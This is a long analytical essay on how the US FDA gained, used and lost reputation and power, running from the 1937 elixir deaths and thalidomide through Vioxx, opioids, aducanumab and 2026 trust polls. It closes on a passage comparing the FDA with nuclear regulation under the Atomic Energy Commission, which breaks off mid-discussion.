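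The AMA broke the story, but FDA officials soon became its heroes as they flew around the country with reporters. ACSH, a science advocacy group, gives similar credit to the AMA, local doctors, health departments, telephone and telegraph companies, and even Massengill. The press had at first played down the deaths, portraying the victims as black patients in the South being treated for venereal disease. Whittington calls this inaccurate, since the product sold nationally and many victims were children. Attention grew when the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a throat infection. FDA officials then argued for a licensing system for all new drugs.

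Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a firm had to submit evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object and could extend this to 180. If it did not object in that time, the firm could start selling.

Events happened in roughly the order the agency claim predicts. The FDA had sought stronger powers for years without success, the public then saw it perform well, and Congress acted within months. But the praise and the deaths came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led Congress to act. The sources also differ on whether the FDA had already been seeking power over new drugs. The Asterisk reviewer reports that it had, but the FDA's own history doesn't list this among the agency's main demands. According to Junod, the clause on new drugs appeared soon after the deaths, with relatively little discussion.

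### Powers the agency assumed

The 1938 Act required drugs to be safe but did not require them to work. FDA officials got around this by ruling that worthless treatments for serious diseases such as cancer and diabetes were "unsafe". According to Whittington, they went on to weigh each drug's benefits against its harms. Opponents argued that the statute gave the FDA no say in whether a drug worked, and that doctors should judge this case by case. In the 1950s, officials also began to demand advance approval of package inserts and marketing brochures. They required new applications, with trials, for weaker doses of drugs already on sale.

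The time limit was also flexible, because a reviewer could declare an application incomplete, list what was missing and require the firm to resubmit. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, so that no drug was approved because someone forgot about it.

Doctors and academic researchers were probably the FDA's most important audience in these years. Just before the war, FDA scientists published advice on trial design in the AMA's journal under the name of the AMA's council, with a note that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation". FDA officials also consulted academic specialists, as the council did. In the 1950s the AMA closed its testing laboratory and stopped issuing its seal, which opened its journal to far more advertising. The FDA became the main judge of drugs partly because the AMA, its private rival, had given up that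 role.

The FDA's own expertise was still modest. In 1960, about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, and several worked half-time. Pay was low, and reviewers often left for drug firms. Junod judges that officials at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about good trials than the FDA did in the early 1960s. The 1938 Act let the FDA make rules for experimental drugs, but the agency did not use this authority to regulate trials until 1961.

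### Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, because they expected it to be easy. The applicant was Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati.

Kelsey's recollections, mostly from interviews decades later, describe a team's work more than one person's. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist asked how much of the drug the body absorbed. Kelsey found that the clinical reports were mostly testimonials. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting that some long-term users had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the hands and feet. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had known of the letter but hadn't mentioned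 it in several phone calls. He later suggested that poor diet might be the cause. In May she wrote to him that the firm apparently knew of the nerve damage and had not been forthright about it.

She also asked about pregnancy, reasoning that if a few months of the drug could harm an adult's nerves, nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only late pregnancy and refused to do more, though it offered a warning label. It wanted to sell the drug before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history from a Washington public broadcaster, quotes her reply to such pressure: "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs."

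On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admits she was surprised. Her objections had been largely theoretical, based on the lack of proof that the drug was safe.

The FDA did less well over the next few months. Officials assumed that only the thirty or forty doctors named in the application had the drug, and that Merrell had warned them all. They did not ask for a full list until April 1962, and it contained more than 1,000 names. Merrell's staff had told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not worry much about keeping records. Inspectors then had to visit each doctor. The FDA eventually linked about ten American cases of limb defects to the trial supplies, and at least seven more to pills obtained abroad.

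### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1958, at first about prices. Firms defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, and senators then began to examine that research. The FDA's chief counsel, William Goodrich, later said that the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". Witnesses described poor trials that had been used to support mediocre drugs. The FDA helped to draft a reform bill, but by the summer of 1962 it was foundering.

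In July, Morton Mintz of *The Washington Post* published an article about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story, in what he calls "a carefully timed leak". Kelsey's memoir supports this account. She writes that Kefauver's group also put her name forward for the medal, after officials had announced that year's winners.

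The timing of the thalidomide episode is some of Carpenter's best evidence, because it partly separates the disaster from the change in what people believed about the agency. The FDA knew about the German birth defects in November 1961. In the spring of 1962, Helen Taussig, an eminent heart specialist, described them to a House committee that was considering stronger drug laws. But the bill was still in trouble in July, when people began to read about Kelsey.

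Kelsey instead believed the law passed because of the news of how widely Merrell had distributed the drug. That news gave Congress a reason to regulate drug firms, whatever it thought of the FDA. Both stories reached the public at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

Under the amendments, a firm could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected; the FDA had to approve it. Firms had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. For the first time, the FDA could order drugs off the market, and it had to re-examine those it had approved since 1938. Senator Jacob Javits, worried that patients had taken thalidomide without knowing it was experimental, added a requirement that people consent to taking experimental drugs.

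### Phased trials

The FDA began to write rules for trials before the new law had passed. Junod takes this as a sign that officials felt surer of the authority they had held since 1938. Under the rules of 1963, a firm had to file its animal data and trial plans before it gave a drug to people, and the testing then went through phases. Ban, writing about psychiatric drugs, describes them:

- Phase I usually gives the drug to healthy people, to find a safe range of doses.
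- Phase II is the first test in patients with a particular disease.
- Phase III gathers evidence on whether the drug works, how safe it is and what the best dose is.

After the war, academic researchers, including the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and Harry Gold of Cornell, had largely worked out this approach by setting out stages for drug testing. The FDA made following their advice a condition of selling a drug. *Robust Action and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity in a Bureaucratic Cohort* (Carpenter, Moore and colleagues, 2007) studies the group of FDA scientists behind the rules.

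There is more dispute about the rules for showing that a drug works. The statute required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies but did not define those terms. Cohrssen (2016), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the demand for new trials "a power grab by regulators" and points out that the law also allowed comparison with past patients. Junod's account partly answers him. Scientists had testified to Congress that a well-controlled study needed, at a minimum, control groups and random allocation of patients. Officials largely followed that advice, and the FDA's detailed rules of 1970 did accept historical comparisons.

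| Power | What the agency did in practice | What the statutes gave |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a new drug | Reviewers sent back incomplete applications | A time limit in 1938, which Congress removed in 1962 |
| Refusing a drug that does not work | Officials called worthless drugs for serious diseases "unsafe" | Explicit power in 1962 |
| Regulating trials | Nothing until 1961 | General authority in 1938, much stronger in 1962 |
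| Dividing trials into phases | Rules of 1963 | Left to the agency |
| Requiring patients' consent | Many thalidomide patients did not know they were in a trial | Explicit requirement in 1962 |

In 1966 the FDA hired the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences to re-examine the older drugs, and the Academy assembled thirty panels of experts. Even with its new powers, the FDA relied on a more eminent body to judge the prescribing habits of thousands of doctors.

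### What a firm's standing was worth

Doctors divided reputable firms from disreputable ones before the government did. By 1900, patent medicines accounted for 72% of drug sales. The AMA gave its seal to "ethical" products that met its standards, and federal regulators often relied on its council's analysis. After 1938, the FDA developed its testing system with what Whittington calls a favoured set of professors and drug company researchers. Some respected firms therefore helped develop the methods, although the makers of all new drugs had to submit safety evidence.

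There is little evidence that such firms wanted the laws. Drug makers fought the bills of the 1930s, and the industry disliked Kefauver's hearings. According to the Asterisk reviewer, some firms had started using randomised trials before 1962, and presumably found the new standard easier to meet.

A firm's record affected how reviewers treated it, but informally. Because Merrell had kept quiet about nerve damage, Kelsey's team would not accept its reassurances and asked it to question its investigators. Yet when Germany withdrew the drug, the FDA trusted Merrell to warn doctors and went more than four months without checking. Close relationships with reviewers may also have helped firms. Kelsey had heard that, before her time, drug companies commonly took reviewers to expensive restaurants.

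The FDA began to weigh more formally the records of doctors who ran trials. Around 1960, officials caught one doctor falsifying data, and the Justice Department prosecuted him. The FDA later developed a procedure for barring unreliable investigators from receiving experimental drugs.

Merrell's conduct led to the 1962 rules on consent and supervision, which applied equally to firms that had been careful with their trials. One firm's bad conduct can therefore deprive its competitors of the lighter rules that their own reputations might have earned.

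### Disasters, industry or Congress?

Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedies. The FDA's history strongly supports this explanation, since both major laws came within a year of a drug disaster. Thalidomide also led countries around the world to tighten their drug laws, and even governments that had not kept the drug off the market gained powers. This fits the finding by Aghion and colleagues that people may demand regulation without trusting officials, and it seriously weakens any claim that an agency needs a good reputation to grow.

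Disasters seem to explain when Congress acted, while the earlier work of the FDA and its allies explains much of what Congress passed. Cohrssen notes that a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have prevented the thalidomide tragedy, which was a failure of safety. The idea for the requirement came from FDA practice and from years of hearings before the crisis. Banbar had also harmed people for years without leading to a law. The consent rule, however, was a direct response to what Merrell had done.

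Industry might also have wanted the laws as a barrier to new competitors. The economist George Stigler and other capture theorists argued that large firms use regulation to put small ones at a disadvantage, and costly trials may well have had that effect after 1962. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires deliberate action by the industry, and most of the recorded lobbying opposed the laws. Some firms could still have quietly supported them, since an industry's public position can hide disagreement among its members.

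Congress's own motives are harder to separate from Carpenter's account, in which the FDA's reputation won it power. Kefauver wanted a drug bill and his staff promoted Kelsey to get one, so he may have manufactured that reputation because he needed a heroine. The law itself slightly favours Carpenter's account, because Kefauver had started with high prices and the law dealt mainly with testing and safety. But the industry's defence of its research costs had already pushed the hearings towards those subjects.

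### Carpenter's critics

In his review *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology), Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, praises the book's historical scholarship but thinks it explains regulators poorly. He argues that officials want new responsibilities and bigger budgets, and that they delay products because they fear blame for approving a harmful one. Kelsey's medal fits his argument, since later reviewers knew that the FDA's most famous achievement was refusing to approve a drug.

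Carpenter's evidence answers part of this. An agency bent only on expansion would hardly have left its authority over trials unused for more than twenty years, and officials' self-interest can't explain why doctors, scientists and Congress went along with them. But the history doesn't show how many useful drugs the FDA delayed, so we can't tell from it whether the agency's caution did more good than harm. *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Carpenter's book the most comprehensive study of a regulatory agency ever written, but finds him too dismissive of the "drug lag", the complaint that new drugs reached Americans later than Europeans.

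Miller also complains that Carpenter ignores information cascades, in which people come to believe something because others keep repeating it. The leak that Carpenter himself discovered supports this criticism, since newspaper readers in 1962 learned about the FDA's competence from a story that a senator's staff had chosen. They heard much less about the months in which the agency failed to find out who had the drug.

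Whittington accepts most of Carpenter's facts but judges them differently. In his view, officials exploited public fears, and sometimes stoked them, to extend their reach. His review is subtitled "how regulators entrenched and extended their own power". His agreement with Carpenter on how the FDA gained its power is some evidence for that account, since a reader suspicious of regulators had good reason to look for flaws in it.

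Flexibility is a weakness of Carpenter's theory. The Marginal Revolution post, though admiring, notes that concern for reputation can make the FDA too strict or too loose. Almost any decision would then fit the theory, unless the theory can be used to predict which audience the agency will try to please.

### What one successful agency can prove

*Regulating by Repute*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, contrasts Carpenter's book with public choice theory, which predicts that officials will serve themselves or the firms they oversee. If drug regulation went well for decades, as Carpenter argues, that one case shows such failure is not inevitable. The FDA's history also shows that an agency can exercise a power for years before a statute confirms it.

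The FDA's history can't show how often a good reputation brings an agency power. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the FDA interested him because people respected it so highly even as they fought over its decisions. A study that starts with an admired and powerful agency leaves out admired agencies that stayed weak, as Wiley's bureau arguably did for thirty years.

In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster coincided with an existing campaign for reform and a flattering story about the FDA, so the effect of the agency's reputation is hard to separate from the other two. A better test would be a disaster that the public blamed on the agency at a time when reformers had a bill ready. If Congress still granted the agency wide discretion, the flattering stories would look much less important.

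After 1962, it becomes even harder to tell whether the FDA's reputation led to its power or resulted from it. Junod describes the review of older drugs as an invaluable education for FDA officials in how to conduct trials. The agency's new powers were helping to create the competence that people admired.

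## How the FDA's reputation was spent and challenged since the 1970s

If a good reputation gives an agency power, a damaged one should reduce that power. The FDA's history since the 1960s offers several tests of this idea, because critics attacked the agency first for slowness and later for carelessness. When they complained of slowness, Congress and the FDA created faster routes to approval and set deadlines for reviews. Congress usually gave the agency more power after an approved drug did harm.

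### The drug lag

In 1979 Wardell complained in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* that the FDA took an average of 34 months to approve a new drug. The law allowed six months, but since 1962 drugs had no longer gone on sale automatically when that deadline passed. Patients abroad had safely used some of the drugs delayed by this "drug lag" for years.

Wardell, a pharmacologist, had ties to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. But Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) agreed with much of the complaint. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) put the average at 20 months, 17 of them due to the FDA and three to the firms, and found that some foreign countries had approved important drugs sooner. The two averages probably cover different sets of applications.

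The criticism damaged the FDA's performative reputation, mainly with legislators, drug firms and research doctors. Few of these critics doubted that its scientists could judge a drug. The agency responded by speeding up its reviews, without any new law. According to GAO's *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow* (1981), the FDA approved important new drugs submitted in 1979 and 1980 an average of 36% faster than those submitted in 1976 and 1977. That figure may overstate the improvement, since the average excluded applications still awaiting a decision.

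Launch dates alone do not show how much American patients lost. Europeans also got thalidomide first, and getting a drug earlier helps patients only if the drug turns out to be good.

### AIDS activists and the faster routes

Most people waiting for a delayed drug don't know about it, but AIDS patients in the 1980s followed the trials. Many expected to die before the FDA finished its reviews. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, recalls that patients could not get a drug outside a trial and that the FDA then took several years to approve it. He thinks this rigid system suited other diseases but failed for HIV.

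In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Its members wanted the agency to let dying people take more risks, and they had learned enough about trial design to argue with officials about it. The FDA had already begun to relax its rules. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* recounts that the agency formalised access to experimental drugs outside trials in 1987 and created a "fast track" for drugs against fatal diseases in 1988. A "parallel track" for patients who could not join a trial followed in 1990. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists with cutting approval times by two years or more and with winning seats for patients on federal advisory bodies.

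The most important change was accelerated approval, introduced in 1992. It lets a firm sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that probably predicts a benefit, such as a count of immune cells. The firm must then confirm the benefit in further trials. The campaign against the FDA therefore gave it more discretion, because its officials now decided which surrogates were good enough. The FDA also repaired its moral reputation with a group that had accused it of letting people die.

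The new routes soon served patients with many other diseases. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than half of the drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 used an expedited route or a special designation, such as the one for rare diseases. More than one in ten approvals since 1992 relied on a surrogate endpoint. In 2012 Congress added a "breakthrough" designation, one of four expedited programmes listed in *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review*.

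Some of the original campaigners regret where this led. Writing in The Nation in 2023, a veteran AIDS activist called the old FDA "sclerotic" but accused today's patient groups of distorting the AIDS activists' fight, sometimes in collusion with drug companies, to dismantle the agency. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions* concludes that early access did not always give AIDS patients the best outcome.

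### User fees and the clock

The FDA needed more reviewers to speed up its work. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug firms pay the FDA for each application, and the FDA spends the money on staff. In return, the FDA agreed to review priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six months and all others within twelve. It had to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. A 1997 law cut the longer deadline to ten months.

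The fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to a review for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The same review credits the law with cutting the median approval time from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the law. Figures from GAO suggest that much of the improvement came earlier. CancerNetwork's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times* reports that the average fell from 33 months in 1987 to 19 in 1992, before the fees could have had much effect. But KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the same fall for 1991 to 2001. The fees' share of the credit is therefore uncertain.

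The FDA is partly funded by the firms it regulates, which leaves it open to the charge of capture. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter rejected capture as an explanation for most of the agency's history, because drug makers and the American Medical Association had strongly opposed many of its growing powers. This argument is weaker for the fees, because the industry was part of the deal that created them. But patient groups also wanted the deal, and under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, a critic would still have to show that it moved policy away from the public interest.

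Some politicians wanted to go further and let outside bodies review drugs. Miller, the former FDA official who criticised Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a pilot between 1992 and 1994 in which the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit consultancy, reviewed five applications to change drugs already on sale. Mitre reached the same conclusion as the FDA each time, in two to four months and for $20,000 to $70,000 each. Such applications are easier to review than new drug applications, so the pilot is weak evidence of how Mitre would have handled a new drug. Carpenter saw the bills to extend such experiments as a threat to the FDA's gatekeeping power, and Congress did not pass them.

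### Drugs approved near the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that review deadlines set two parts of the FDA's reputation against each other. A missed deadline is immediately visible and puts the agency's income at risk, whereas a hasty approval damages its credibility as an expert body only years later, if ever. The agency therefore has good reason to finish on time.

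Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared later safety problems in drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those in drugs approved at other times. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of withdrawal on safety grounds were 5.5 times as high. The odds were 4.4 times as high for a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, and 3.3 times as high for the maker's dropping a version of the drug. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the first figure was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

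The drugs approved near a deadline included Vioxx, Bextra, Rezulin and Baycol, all of which later left the market, CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported. The FDA disputed the data. That July, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch", and released his data, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

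| Version | Severe safety problems, approved near a deadline | Severe safety problems, approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008, corrected | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, with an odds ratio of roughly 3.4. Moving three or four drugs from one column to the other would change the result considerably, so both sides cared a great deal about individual warnings.

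The 2012 study sought stronger evidence for the finding. It first measured the chance of approval in each month of review for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. For other drugs, approval was most likely in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it. That shift is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when officials made decisions.

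The second part followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the firm's experience. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. The researchers suggest that hurried officials neglected the last stage of a review, when they settle the label and plan how to manage risks.

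Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. Using a cleaned data set, they found no statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter had a published result to defend.

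Later evidence from outside the dispute gives Carpenter some support. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in other months, and that these drugs have more reports of serious harm. No user fee or legal deadline explains a December rush. The researchers suspect that officials like to finish pending work before the year ends, and that people judge a regulator by how many drugs it approves because that number is immediately visible. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many people benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so the total effect on health could be good or bad.

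The deadlines pleased drug firms, patients and Congress but strained the FDA's technical reputation among safety researchers and its own staff. In one survey, 18% of FDA medical officers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe remains in dispute, but they gave critics a reason to doubt the agency's judgement.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached the market in 1999 after a priority review. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not dictate the wording of a label, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002 over how to describe the risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

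Two months later David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had estimated the deaths, told a Senate committee that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx and that his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Many doctors now doubted the FDA's technical ability to spot harm after approval, and legislators doubted its moral integrity because the managers seemed to be protecting an earlier decision. Morrison and White's model predicts similar behavior from a regulator that fears admitting a mistake, although part of the delay was due to the FDA's lack of legal power.

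Congress expanded the FDA's powers in 2007 even though the agency's reputation had suffered, so reputation alone does not decide an agency's power. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act let the agency order label changes, require further trials after approval and restrict how firms sold risky drugs.

Carpenter believes that the FDA's reputation and power both declined from about 1997, as conservative politics and the global drug industry grew stronger. Miller argues that its power increased, citing its new legal powers and growing budgets. Both can be right about power if Carpenter means the agency's influence over firms and politicians and Miller means its legal authority. Miller agrees that the FDA's reputation declined, but blames excessive caution, citing longer trials and rising development costs. Firms can also run longer trials for reasons unrelated to the FDA.

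The Vioxx case cannot show whether distrust of a regulator leads to more regulation, because the public lost trust in the FDA and Merck at the same time. Distrust of firms can raise demand for regulation by itself, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

### Opioids

The FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label stating that its slow release "is believed to reduce" the drug's potential for abuse. The maker, Purdue Pharma, had no trial showing this, and users soon learned to crush the pills. The medical officer who oversaw the review later went to work for Purdue. The FDA removed the claim and added a black-box warning in 2001, after sales and overdoses had risen steeply.

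This damaged the agency's technical reputation, since it had endorsed a claim without good evidence, and its moral reputation, because of the reviewer's new job. Its standing fell among grieving families, state governments and eventually Congress. It fell further in 2013, when the FDA approved Zohydro, a strong opioid, after its advisers had voted 11 to 2 against it. The governor of Massachusetts, who no longer trusted the agency, banned the drug in his state, but a federal judge blocked the ban because it would undermine the FDA's authority to decide which drugs Americans could buy.

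In 2017 the agency also asked the maker of another opioid, Opana ER, to stop selling it because of the harm from abuse, the first request of its kind. The failure of oversight again led to wider powers in 2018, when Congress let the agency demand studies of whether opioids still work after long use and require safer packaging.

### Aducanumab

The FDA sided with patients against its own scientific advisers when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped two trials of the drug in 2019 because it seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the positive trial was enough to show that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval on the grounds that it removed plaques from the brain. Officials had not asked the advisers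 to consider that route.

Families and the Alzheimer's Association, the main patient group, had campaigned for the FDA to approve Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. After the agency approved it, three of its advisers resigned. The acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation into her staff's contacts with Biogen, and a congressional inquiry later found those contacts irregular. The approval therefore hurt the agency's technical reputation with scientists and its procedural reputation with Congress.

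Other institutions then stopped deferring to the FDA. Several large hospitals declined to give aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for it outside trials, though it normally covers drugs that the FDA has approved. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. The FDA kept its legal power, but its approval was no longer enough to get a drug to patients. In Carpenter's terms, it had lost part of its conceptual power to Medicare.

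At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals. The agency can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants one, and can withdraw a drug more quickly if the trial fails.

### The emergency authorisations of 2020

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product that "may be effective" if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. In March 2020 the agency authorised hospitals to use hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, after President Trump had praised the drug as a treatment. It revoked the authorisation in June, when trials showed no benefit. In August it authorised plasma from recovered patients, a day after Trump had accused FDA staff of delaying treatments for political reasons. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated how many lives the plasma would save and apologised the next day.

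Politicians had interfered with the FDA before 2020. Miller recalls that a commissioner in George W. Bush's administration overruled a decision to let a contraceptive pill be sold without a prescription, and that one under Bill Clinton pushed through a female condom that the health secretary favoured. But in 2020 the pressure was public, and it damaged the FDA's procedural and technical reputations with scientists.

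Officials then restored some of the FDA's reputation. In the autumn they wanted vaccine makers to follow trial volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose, which would push any authorisation past the presidential election. The White House resisted, but the FDA published the standard anyway. Nine drug companies had already promised not to seek authorisation before they had adequate results. Firms sometimes need the regulator to have a good reputation as much as the regulator does, and these companies had an obvious motive for their promise, since few people would take a vaccine that seemed to have been authorised for political reasons.

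Congress left the emergency power largely as it was, and the agency itself set the stricter standard. Survey evidence on the public's reaction is mixed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026), surveys that asked whether the agencies would "do the right thing" about the pandemic show trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) falling by nearly 20 percentage points before 2023, with the FDA following a similar path. Surveys that asked whether the agencies gave trustworthy information show little change.

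### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in 2010 that the public still trusted the FDA, "though not as much as it used to", and that the next five to ten years would be critical. The worst disruption came later, in March 2025, when the health department, newly under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". The former employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk could not count how many old colleagues had left.

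The leadership has been equally unstable. Vinay Prasad, who ran the vaccine division, resigned in March 2026, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, followed in May. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) attributes Makary's exit to scientific disputes, firings and leaks. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of the president's son, then ran the agency until 30 November, when Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting head. Two weeks earlier, Trump had withdrawn his nominee for permanent commissioner because Republican senators' support was weakening. Acting heads can usually serve only 210 days. Some analysts quoted in Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026) expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

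In 2025 the agency added another fast route, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aims to decide within one or two months on drugs that serve what the agency calls national priorities. ABC News reported that Brenner was among the few leaders who oversaw the programme, that the drugs were ones the administration favoured, and that congressional Democrats and outside lawyers questioned whether it met the FDA's own standards. Patients demanded speed in the 1980s, but the main audience for the vouchers is the White House. The programme harms the agency's procedural reputation, because rival firms cannot be sure that officials are treating them equally.

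Several organisations have polled the public about the FDA. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,904 adults in August 2026. The health research group KFF has run a series of polls. NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says* and The Independent's *Fewer than half of Americans trust the FDA and CDC* report two of them. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, ran another poll in 2026.

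| Question | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the FDA gives trustworthy health information | 73% (September 2024) | 59% (August 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Trust the FDA's recommendations at least a fair amount | 65% (June 2023) | 53% (about January 2025) | KFF, in NewsNation |
| Trust the FDA | – | 53% (2026) | de Beaumont Foundation |
| Confident that federal health agencies can ensure prescription drugs are safe and effective | – | 46% (2025) | KFF, in The Independent |
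| Confident that the FDA acts without outside interference | – | 36% (April 2026) | KFF |

In Annenberg's surveys, the share of respondents who were "very confident" in the FDA fell from 23% to 11%, but confidence in their own doctors barely changed, at 87%, so the public has not simply lost trust in medicine.

The recent turmoil is only part of the cause, since KFF recorded a fall of 12 points before Kennedy took office. Party loyalty also matters a great deal. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Democrats drove the decline in 2025, when their confidence in the three main health agencies dropped from 87–94% to 65–70%. Some of them were probably judging the president rather than anything the FDA had done. Yet people distinguish the agencies' staff from their leaders. In a February 2026 survey described in CIDRAP's *Poll*, 67% were confident in career scientists at the health agencies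 and 43% in the people running them.

The public trusts drug companies even less. Only 21% of respondents in KFF's April 2026 poll trusted them to act in the public's interest.

Distrust has not stopped the agency from using its powers. In April 2025 Brenner told vaccine officials to delay an expected decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it a month later, with restrictions and follow-up requirements of a kind it had not imposed before. Novavax had to accept them, whatever doctors or the public thought of the officials who set them.

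## Nuclear power and aviation when trust in the regulator or the firm failed

The FDA kept its legal powers after each of its scandals, and often gained more. But Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, after the agency had regulated civilian nuclear power for twenty years. Other countries had long accepted the judgement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but in 2019 they lost confidence in it within three days of a crash.

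### A regulator with something to sell

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mainly for weapons. A 1954 law let private firms into the field and gave the agency two more jobs, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), an official history, concludes that the AEC put weapons and promotion ahead of safety, and that this gradually undermined public confidence in its safety work.

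Officials hurried because they feared the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts reported privately that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway. Under its two-step licensing, a utility needed only "reasonable assurance" of safety to start building and could settle the remaining questions before it applied to operate. That was defensible given how little anyone knew about reactors, but it meant that a utility would have spent most of the money for a plant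 by the time the AEC had to decide whether it was safe. Part of the Lake Erie reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core quickly to keep the fuel from melting. In the small reactors of the 1950s, engineers trusted the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. Utilities later ordered much larger plants, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) task force acknowledged that a melted core might break out of the containment.

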